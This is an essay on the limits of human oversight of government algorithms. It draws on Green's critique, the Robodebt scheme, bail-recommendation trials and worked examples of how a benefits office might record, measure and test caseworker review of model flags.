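*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict or attach conditions to decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight described in these policies, because they tend to follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. The policies therefore make flawed systems look safe to adopt, and shift blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it.

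A wrongful arrest in Detroit fits the second claim well. Police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong about 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but the chief and the vendors had given them a system with that error rate.

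Green finds similar reasoning in *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that isn't allowed to change any is useless. If the court didn't trust the score, it should have examined the score instead of relying on the judge.

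He proposes instead that an agency justify each system in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then obtain public approval. That would stop an office from buying a poor model and adding a caseworker as an afterthought.

The claim that people can't oversee algorithms now looks too broad. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County limited the damage from a faulty score, and lenders with a slider made better loans on average. Green himself mentions the Allegheny result as an exception. His point about blame doesn't depend on that claim, because he argues that even reliable overseers would let agency leaders escape responsibility for choosing the system. This seems avoidable if leaders have to answer separately for that choice, but few organisations will arrange this unless they are forced to.

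A good reply to Green is that somebody has to answer the woman. A named caseworker can listen to her, explain the decision, admit a mistake and restore the payment. Some philosophers hold that a machine can be accountable because people can modify or delete it, but deleting the model would not tell her why she lost her money. Elish also thinks it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because society can't hold machines accountable in the same way.

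The reply works only if the caseworker has the authority to change the decision, enough time, and information from outside the model. Checking the month's 150 flags takes five hours at two minutes each, or 75 hours at half an hour each. A manager who pays for five hours has decided how careful the checks will be, and should answer for the mistakes a longer check would have caught. The caseworker should answer for how they used the time they had.

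### Reasons for disagreeing but not for agreeing

Offices often make it harder to override a tool than to agree with it. In Allegheny County, Green notes, staff who override the tool must justify the decision in writing and get a supervisor's approval. The rule seems sensible because many overrides do harm and having to write a reason may discourage careless ones, but it also makes agreeing with the tool the safe choice for staff.

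An invented calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Let $q$ be the chance that a flagged claim is improper. Suppose a caseworker expects 10 units of trouble for paying an improper claim and 10 for stopping a proper one. Clearing the claim then costs the caseworker $10q$ on average and stopping it costs $10(1-q)$, so the caseworker clears claims when $q$ is below 0.5. If clearing a claim also requires a written reason and a signature, worth 2 units of effort, the caseworker clears it only when

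$$10q + 2 < 10(1-q), \quad \text{that is, when } q < 0.4.$$

A caseworker who agreed with the model can also blame it for a mistake. Suppose this reduces the caseworker's trouble for stopping a proper claim from 10 units to 4. The condition becomes $10q + 2 < 4(1-q)$, and the cut-off falls to about 0.14. The caseworker would then stop payments to people who are 80% likely to be entitled to them.

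Requiring the same paperwork for both decisions raises the cut-off only to about 0.29. The rest of the gap comes from unequal blame, and the office can close it only by treating a wrongly stopped payment as seriously as a wrongly continued one.

The earlier findings on lenient recommendations and on judges facing re-election fit this account. Neither separates the effect of expected blame from other motives, since a judge who wanted to look tough before an election would also detain more people. Green cites research in which automation reduced operators' sense of responsibility, and this reduction would have a similar effect even if nobody feared punishment.

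The Chinese lender that brought back its loan officers made them write reasons for their final decisions, not only for departures from the AI. At ten minutes each, writing reasons for all 150 decisions would take the benefits office 25 hours a month. The office could save time by requiring reasons only for every override and for a random sample of agreements, chosen after the caseworker has decided. The last item on the input form suggested earlier should be changed to request a reason from everyone, not only from those who disagree.

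Pressure to override the system can also do harm. Some European guidance treats a decision as automated if the reviewer agrees with the system too often. A manager who responded by setting a quota for overrides would get more of them, but would have no reason to expect good ones.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, gave the people it accused a way to add facts and used it against them. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method, known as income averaging:

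1. Take the person's pay for the year from tax office records.
2. Divide it evenly among the fortnights of that year.
3. Compare each average with the earnings the person reported for that fortnight.
4. Invite the person to explain any gap.
5. If they don't explain it, demand repayment.

Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, and many recipients' income varied. For example, a hypothetical recipient works for 13 fortnights of the year at A$2,000 a fortnight, earning A$26,000. In the other 13 fortnights they have no job, truthfully report no earnings and receive a benefit. Averaging assigns them A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the system calculates an overpayment of A$425 in each fortnight without work, or A$5,525 in total, when they were not overpaid at all. Averaging also understates their pay in the fortnights they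 worked, but they received no benefit then, so the errors don't cancel out.

A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on the Robodebt scheme in 2023. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, before the scheme staff contacted recipients, examined their files and used legal powers to get information from employers. They reviewed around 20,000 cases for each year. The new scheme targeted 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and its designers aimed to remove staff from the process as far as possible.

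Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with five-year-old records that nobody had told them to keep. If they failed, the department could add a 10% penalty, withhold part of their current benefits, take their tax refunds or send debt collectors. For some periods its letters didn't include a phone number, and they didn't explain how it had calculated the debt, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

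Staff could do little to help. In January 2017 a whistleblower at the agency reported that officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence recipients or employers had already sent. The department dismissed the claims as incorrect but introduced a manual check, which the royal commission took as tacit confirmation of some of the staff's concerns. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that, in the main online phase, there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them.

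Officials had early warnings. The pilot suggested that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. Lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that ministers approved in 2015 did not mention averaging and promised no change in how the department assessed income. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017, officials concealed critical information and the Ombudsman found that the scheme complied with the law.

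The government's chief legal adviser contradicted this in September 2019, and in November the government stopped raising debts on averages alone. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The New Daily (2023) puts the 2020 class action settlement at A$1.2 billion. These sums probably overlap. The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission knew of people with alleged debts who had died by suicide, and found that their deaths had not led either department to review the whole scheme.

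The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, including Scott Morrison, the minister who let the department develop the proposal and later became prime minister. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department while officials were preparing the proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared Morrison and the other three of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution, because key admissions made during its investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial. Taxpayers paid the refunds, and the findings against the two officials came more than a decade after the scheme began.

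### How a reply box moves the burden of proof

Robodebt formally included several of the steps recommended earlier for the benefits office. The department notified people, gave them an income figure and let them respond. But unlike the recommended process, it treated the lack of a convincing reply as proof of overpayment, when it had no other proof that the person was overpaid in any particular fortnight.

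Officials then used the reply box to defend the method. When the Ombudsman questioned averaging again in 2018, they answered that they used it only if the person had not taken the opportunity to provide information. Green's complaint about human oversight applies here too, with the recipient in the reviewer's place. Internal legal advice even seems to have assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report a change in income, which in effect blamed recipients for an error in arithmetic.

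A useful test is whether the organisation would have enough evidence to act if it had never invited a reply. If it wouldn't, silence can't make up for the missing evidence, because honest people also fail to reply. The benefits office comes close to failing this test, since it stops payments to every flagged claimant who doesn't answer its letter.

Whoever can get the evidence more easily should normally have to get it. The Australian department had the power to demand records from employers, whereas a former shop assistant might have to find an employer that had closed. The benefits office could likewise ask employers about the claimants who don't reply. Some claimants would still need to give their own account, but it would add to the office's evidence rather than replace it.

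The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which would help keep the burden on the institution. It recommended that people have ample opportunity to challenge a proposed debt before the agency sent it for recovery, and that the agency not recover a disputed debt unless the law expressly allowed it. It also recommended a six-year limit on recovering old debts, a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms.

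### How fair people think it is

Many of Robodebt's targets wanted to speak to a person and couldn't. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied how much a human decision-maker changes people's opinions. They first interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes to holidaymakers, using Amsterdam's planned system for detecting illegal lets as the example. Many thought a civil servant could correct the AI's mistakes or take account of unusual circumstances. One wanted owners to have a chance to "at least defend and argue", even though some might lie.

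The researchers then ran an online experiment with 223 participants. Each read about a city that used AI to investigate a reported property. In half the scenarios the AI decided whether to send the owner a warning, and in the other half a civil servant looked at the AI's output and decided. The scenarios also varied whether the model used fixed rules or gave a probability, and whether the data came from public records or camera footage.

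Participants rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale when a civil servant decided. They also rated the decision-maker higher on ability, benevolence and integrity. The ability and integrity ratings statistically accounted for the difference in fairness, though people who find a process fair may give it good marks for everything. The average benevolence rating rose from −1.68 to −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, so people still doubted the city's goodwill when a person was in charge. The researchers suggest that this may be because nobody can choose a different city government, or because the warning seemed harsh.

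Neither the type of model nor the source of the data had a clear effect on its own. This is surprising because 20 of the 21 interviewees had judged the system's integrity by the basis for its decisions, and many wanted to know which rule they had supposedly broken.

Earlier experiments had found little or no benefit from adding a person. Yurrita and colleagues point out that the people in most of those scenarios supervised the AI, whereas the person in their own study made the final decision. This suggests an office will gain little trust by saying staff "monitor" its model. But participants reacted to a description of a civil servant, and the study did not test whether such a person would correct errors. A caseworker who confirms every flag could improve ratings just as much, which is the false reassurance Green warns about.

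### A record of each decision

To work out afterwards who should answer for what, the office needs a record made at the time. The record below covers the back-pay case and assumes the woman replied before the payment stopped.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.70 probability that the claim is improper; model version 4; threshold 0.60, set by the head of compliance in January |
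| Data used | Pay of 1,700 euros in March and about 900 in other months, from payroll data dated 2 April |
| Facts added, and by whom | Claimant, 9 April: 800 euros was for work in the autumn. Caseworker, before seeing the score: this employer often reports wages late |
| Checks | Caseworker compared the payslip with the employer's answer on 11 April, and they matched |
| Change | Moved 800 euros from March to the autumn; new score 0.05; payment continues |
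| Reason | Back pay does not reduce a claim under the office's rules |
| Conditions | Named caseworker with authority to clear the claim; 25 minutes spent; no supervisor's approval needed |

The office keeps the original score and pay figures in the record, because if it overwrote them it couldn't later tell whether the model, the data or the caseworker was wrong. It also records which statements somebody checked. If the payslip later proves to be false, the caseworker can show that the employer confirmed it.

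The last row protects staff. A log that records the caseworker's every click but omits the threshold, the workload and the limits on their authority would make it easier to create a moral crumple zone, because it would document only the caseworker's choices. The office should keep the same record for claims where the caseworker agrees with the model. Software can fill in the first two rows, and if the rest takes five minutes per record, 150 records a month would take about 12 hours. Each entry should show when it was made, because people can invent reasons after the fact.

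The woman should be able to see the record of her own case, with other people's personal details removed. She could then point out that a caseworker never opened her payslip, or that the office based its decision on a figure she had already corrected.

Records of individual cases alone would not have exposed Robodebt's central error, which was the decision to use averaging at all. The office therefore needs a second file on the whole system, recording who approved the model and its threshold, what legal advice they had, what the pilot found and which staff warnings they received. Robodebt's file would have had to contain the 2014 legal advice and the pilot's 60% figure, and the officials who went ahead anyway would have had to sign it.

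## Measuring whether the controls work

The benefits office can use its decision records to reconstruct what happened to any one claim. To find out whether its controls reduce errors, it also needs to know which decisions were right and what it would have decided without the controls.

### What to count

The table uses the earlier example in which the office wrote to all 150 flagged claimants before stopping their payments.

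| Measure | Result that month | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proper claims stopped | 40, down from 80 | Unless the office checks every stopped claim, it finds only the people who appeal |
| Improper claims paid | 35, up from 30 | The model never flagged 30 of these, so ordinary reviews won't find them |
| Errors by group | 15 wrongful stops in one group of 40, 25 in the other | The total of 40 hides the gap |
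| Use of the control | 68 of 150 claimants replied | A high reply rate doesn't mean that the replies help |
| Time taken | 34 hours of staff time | It leaves out the claimants' time |
| Results that added facts changed | 45 of 68 replies, 40 of them correctly | Counting only the changes treats the five wrong ones as successes |

The rates of replies and changed results help locate a problem. If few people reply, the letter may be at fault. If many reply but few results change, the office may be asking about the wrong facts, or caseworkers may lack the authority to act on the answers. If results change often but errors don't fall, caseworkers are probably accepting false statements or misjudging true ones.

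The office also needs the "before" figures, which are hard to collect once the new letters have gone out. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) recommends planning this baseline early and documenting the existing procedure exactly. To check for the 30 improper claims that the model misses, the office would have to investigate a random sample of the 850 unflagged claims. Investigating 100 of them at three hours each would take 300 hours and turn up only three or four improper claims. Letters to flagged claimants can't affect the missed claims, so checking such a sample once a year is probably enough.

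### The limits of the override rate

Managers are likely to watch the override rate most closely, because software can count overrides without anyone investigating a claim. But they can't tell from the rate alone whether reviewers are using good judgment. The French data protection authority, CNIL, warns in *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024) that reviewers may accept a system's suggestions blindly or reject them on principle, and that either habit can make results worse.

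Suppose two caseworkers review the same 150 flagged claims, 80 of which are proper, and each clears 60. One reads the files carefully and the other clears claims at random.

| | Careful caseworker | Random caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 40% | 40% |
| Proper claims cleared | 56 | 32 |
| Improper claims cleared | 4 | 28 |
| Errors among the 150 claims | 28 | 76 |

Stopping every claim would have caused 80 errors, so the random caseworker achieved almost nothing despite having the same override rate. Suppose the office then improves its model until only two of its 150 flags are wrong. A caseworker who clears just those two has an override rate of about 1%, and anyone who still cleared 60 would make at least 58 mistakes.

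A high rate of correct overrides means that staff are catching the model's errors, but also that the model makes many of them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that an organisation should not put a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. That is sound advice about buying a model, but an office that already depends on a poor one should keep its caseworkers while it looks for a replacement.

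A low rate of disagreement with the system deserves attention when there is other evidence of carelessness. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) says that the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. A caseworker who agrees 99% of the time but can point to the payslip they read in each case would not be flagged.

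### Randomising what a judge sees

An organisation can measure how much a recommendation helps its staff by showing it in a random half of cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* to compare a judge alone, a judge with an algorithm, and the algorithm alone in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, the judge either releases the person on a signature or demands cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to get out. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), turns age and criminal history into risk scores, and a formula converts these into a recommendation.

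A false positive here means demanding cash bail from somebody who would not have committed a new offence if released on a signature. Nobody can observe this directly, because of selective labels, but randomisation allows a comparison anyway. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 people, of whom an unknown number $N$ would stay out of trouble if released. Chance makes $N$ about the same in both halves. If the judge alone releases 600 of these people and the judge with the algorithm releases 620, the change in false positives is

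$$(N - 620) - (N - 600) = -20.$$

The unknown $N$ cancels out, so the researchers can estimate how much the recommendation changes the number of false positives without knowing how many there are.

The algorithm never decided a case alone, but the researchers could compute its recommendation for everyone. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) give the counts in an earlier version of the paper:

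| | Judge alone | Judge with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Both favour release | 510 | 543 |
| Judge releases, algorithm favours bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge demands bail, algorithm favours release | 89 | 70 |
| Both favour bail | 149 | 173 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

When the judge released someone for whom the algorithm favoured bail, court records show what that person went on to do. For 159 other people, the judge demanded bail against the algorithm's recommendation, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released on a signature. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results the algorithm could have had, given what they observed.

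The recommendation increased the judge's agreement with the algorithm by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly reduce errors of either kind. There was also no significant evidence that the judge chose the right recommendations to override. The algorithm alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, including among non-white people and among men. If unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who goes on to offend, the judge alone was the better choice. At lower ratios, the data were inconclusive. Llama 3, a language model now well behind current ones, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

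The non-significant result does not rule out a moderate effect. In the paper's *Supporting Information*, the standard error for the change in the overall error rate is 3.6 percentage points, so the margin is about seven points in either direction. The researchers calculate there that a trial with 2,000 cases would detect a true five-point change only 30% of the time. They describe the results as an illustration of the method because they analysed interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases.

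By contrast, Angelova and colleagues found that the algorithm did better than most judges in another city. The results may differ partly because they compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate. In Dane County, the algorithm recommended bail in 36% of cases and the judge required it in about 25%, so some of the algorithm's extra false positives come from a harsher cut-off, which the county could change without changing the scores.

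*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results of the full trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The recommendation changed decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new offences, 45% were released on a signature when the court could see the recommendation, compared with 58% when it couldn't. But 28% of people were involved in new criminal activity with the recommendation available and 27% without it, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly.

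The researchers' best guess is that the scores separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly, and that the bail decision would change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If so, even perfect predictions could hardly have reduced crime. Before running a trial, an organisation should therefore ask whether the decision can affect the outcome it plans to measure. The benefits office's decision clearly can, because wrongly stopping someone's benefits is itself the harm being measured.

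The Dane County trial randomised a recommendation, but the office could also randomise a control, perhaps by showing caseworkers the adjustment box on half of the claims. A caseworker who learns that a firm pays late while handling a claim with the box might still remember it on a claim without one, which would make the control look less useful than it is. The office could avoid this by giving the box to only some caseworkers, but it would then need many caseworkers, since a handful could differ a lot in skill.

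### A trial of two letters

If people have a right to be heard, the office should not deny it to half of them for an experiment, but it can test different versions of the notice. Suppose the old letter says that payments will stop in 14 days and that the claimant may respond. The new one lists the recorded pay, asks whether any of it was for earlier work, and gives a phone number. Software randomly picks 75 of the month's 150 flagged claimants to get the new letter.

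Suppose the office wrongly suspends 40 people in the old arm and 20 in the new one. The difference is

$$\frac{40}{75} - \frac{20}{75} = 0.533 - 0.267 \approx 0.27.$$

Even if the letters worked equally well, the two arms would rarely come out exactly the same. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.533 \times 0.467}{75} + \frac{0.267 \times 0.733}{75}} \approx 0.077.$$

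Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, about 0.15, or 15 percentage points. The new letter therefore reduces wrongful suspensions by about 27 points, though the true effect could plausibly be as small as 12 or as large as 42. It is very unlikely to be zero.

One month is enough here only because the effect is so large. If a letter reduced wrongful suspensions by eight points, the effect would probably fall within the margin of error, and narrowing that margin to five points would take about nine months of claims. The trial is also too small to measure improper payments well. If caseworkers wrongly clear three claims in the new arm and none in the old one, the difference is four points, but the margin is slightly above four.

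Comparing effects between groups takes even more data. If claimants are split evenly between two groups, the margin of error is about 21 points for the effect within one group and about 30 points for the difference between the two groups' effects. With six months of claims, the 30 points would fall to about 12. An office that wants to know whether a new letter helps one group more than another has to plan for the extra data from the start.

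These calculations assume that the office later learns the truth about all 150 claims, including those of people who never replied. Suppose it instead counts a wrongful suspension only when somebody appeals. Because the old letter is unhelpful, only four of the 40 people wrongly suspended under it appeal (10%). The new letter explains the process well, so eight of the 20 wrongly suspended under it appeal (40%), and it would appear to cause twice as many wrongful suspensions as the old one.

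The office should check the claims it stopped, because 60 people in this trial are owed their money. Investigating all 150 claims in full would take 450 hours. Asking employers first, at ten minutes each, would take 25 hours and might settle most of them. The office could measure the effect without checking the stopped claims by using the cancelling trick from the bail trial, but it would have to check every claim it paid, and the estimate would be less precise. The investigators shouldn't know which letter a claimant received, in case it affects their judgment.

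The British guidance describes two other designs that don't deny anyone a hearing. An office that can't introduce the new letter everywhere at once could randomise which areas get it first. An office could instead send everyone the same letter and randomise an extra encouragement, such as a reminder call. In either case, it should keep the same version of the model throughout the trial or at least record every change. Otherwise, it can't easily tell whether the results apply to the model it now uses.

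### When added facts go back into training

After a few months, the office will have a file of corrections, and its developers will want to train the next version of the model on them. The result depends on whether anyone has checked that the corrections are right.

Once caseworkers' private information has been checked, it can be built into the model. If investigations confirm their view that a firm reports wages late, a retrained model can allow for it. Caseworkers then have less to add through the control, so a falling override rate is a sign of success. But a caseworker who hasn't heard about the change will count the late reporting twice. The EDPS recommends reassessing the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, because earlier training may no longer apply. For this office, that means updating the list of inputs on the caseworkers' form and repeating the matched-pair test to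 see whether caseworkers still know something the model doesn't.

Unchecked decisions are riskier. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) analyses organisations that train models on their staff's final decisions as if those decisions were correct. Let $m$ be the model's accuracy and $h(m)$ the accuracy of staff who use it. If the next model copies those decisions perfectly, its accuracy will be $h(m)$, and staff will then use that model. In an invented example, office A has $h(m) = 0.45 + 0.5m$ and office B has $h(m) = 0.30 + 0.5m$.

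| Model version | Office A, model | Office A, staff with model | Office B, model | Office B, staff with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| 2 | 80% | 85% | 65% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 85% | 87.5% | 62.5% | 61.3% |
| Eventually | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |

Office A improves until its staff have nothing left to add, while Office B gets worse with each version. The gap between the model and the staff shrinks in both offices, so managers who judge the model by how well it predicts staff decisions would think both were succeeding. They could tell the two apart only by checking some claims against the truth.

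Sühr and colleagues also had 1,408 people each solve ten puzzles with suggestions from models of varying quality. The task was to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, so the researchers knew the best answer. People improved on the suggestions at many levels of model quality, but they sometimes submitted a worse answer than the one suggested, even though the two were fairly easy to compare. Paying for performance did not help. The researchers estimate from these results that, with repeated retraining, performance would settle at about 92% of the best possible value. This is encouraging, but they extrapolated the effect of retraining, and the puzzle is a poor substitute for a benefit claim because it showed people all the facts.

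Staff decisions can also carry bias into the next model. In an experiment by the EU Policy Lab (2025), a team at the European Commission, human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. A "fair" AI reduced gender bias, but the professionals' existing biases still influenced their decisions. If developers trained the next version on those decisions, it could learn the bias that the fair AI was meant to reduce. The false labels from unequal reply rates, described earlier, would have a similar effect.

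Decisions also create feedback by changing claimants' lives. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of feedback loops, includes cases where a decision changes a person's characteristics and the next model trains on the changed data. For example, a claimant whose payments stop might take extra shifts to cover the rent. The next month's payroll would then show another jump in income, which could get the claim flagged again.

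Sühr and colleagues recommend having outside experts verify decisions, or at least training only on those that are very likely to be correct. The office could mark every added fact as checked or unchecked and leave the unchecked ones out of training. It should also keep a random sample of fully investigated claims that developers never train on, and test each new version of the model against it. A sample of only disputed claims would be inadequate because it would leave out everyone who stayed silent.

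### Signs of failure

Trials are occasional, so the office also needs warnings from its everyday records. The ICO dealt with more than 30 employers that use automated recruitment tools and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* (2026). The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

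| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Staff agree with the model nearly 100% of the time | Too little time or fear of blame, unless the model is very accurate | Test staff with planted errors, then reduce caseloads or equalise the paperwork if they miss them |
| The same reason appears word for word in many records | Staff decide first and paste in a reason afterwards | Ask for the particular fact and its source, and reread a random sample |
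| Staff or claimants keep making the same correction | A faulty data feed or a missing input | Fix the source and recheck earlier claims with the same fault |
| Replies come from only one group | The language of the letter, the way to reply, or fear of the office | Translate the letter, phone people who don't reply, and let advisers answer for them |
| Overrides suddenly rise | A data fault or a change to the model | Compare recent inputs with older ones and pause stops until someone finds the cause |
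| Added facts almost never change a result | Staff lack authority, or the form asks about the wrong facts | Have a second person reread a sample of rejected replies |

Near-total agreement is the hardest of these signs to interpret, and the best way to do so is probably to plant errors. The EDPS suggests regularly inserting simulated anomalies where they can't affect real people, and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond. The office could add 20 invented claims to a caseworker's queue over several months, each with a payslip that contradicts the payroll data. A caseworker who confirms nearly every real flag is evidently reading the files if they catch 18 of the 20, but not if they catch only three. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, though, so a good score doesn't prove that a caseworker would notice a subtle mistake.

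The EDPS also suggests auditing a fixed share of decisions, such as 10%, and including different kinds of outcome in the sample. For this office, that means 15 flagged claims a month, some where the caseworker agreed with the model and some where they didn't. After a failure, the EDPS recommends looking for the underlying cause instead of a scapegoat.

Repeated corrections often point to a common cause. Alfrink and colleagues stress the need to monitor people's challenges for flaws in the whole system. If 30 claimants from one firm all write in about March pay, a caseworker who corrects each record helps those 30 but not the others at the firm who never wrote. Somebody has to be able to stop the flags for that firm until the office has fixed the data. The EDPS goes further and suggests that staff who suspect a systemic fault should have the authority to halt the entire system without risking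 reprisals.
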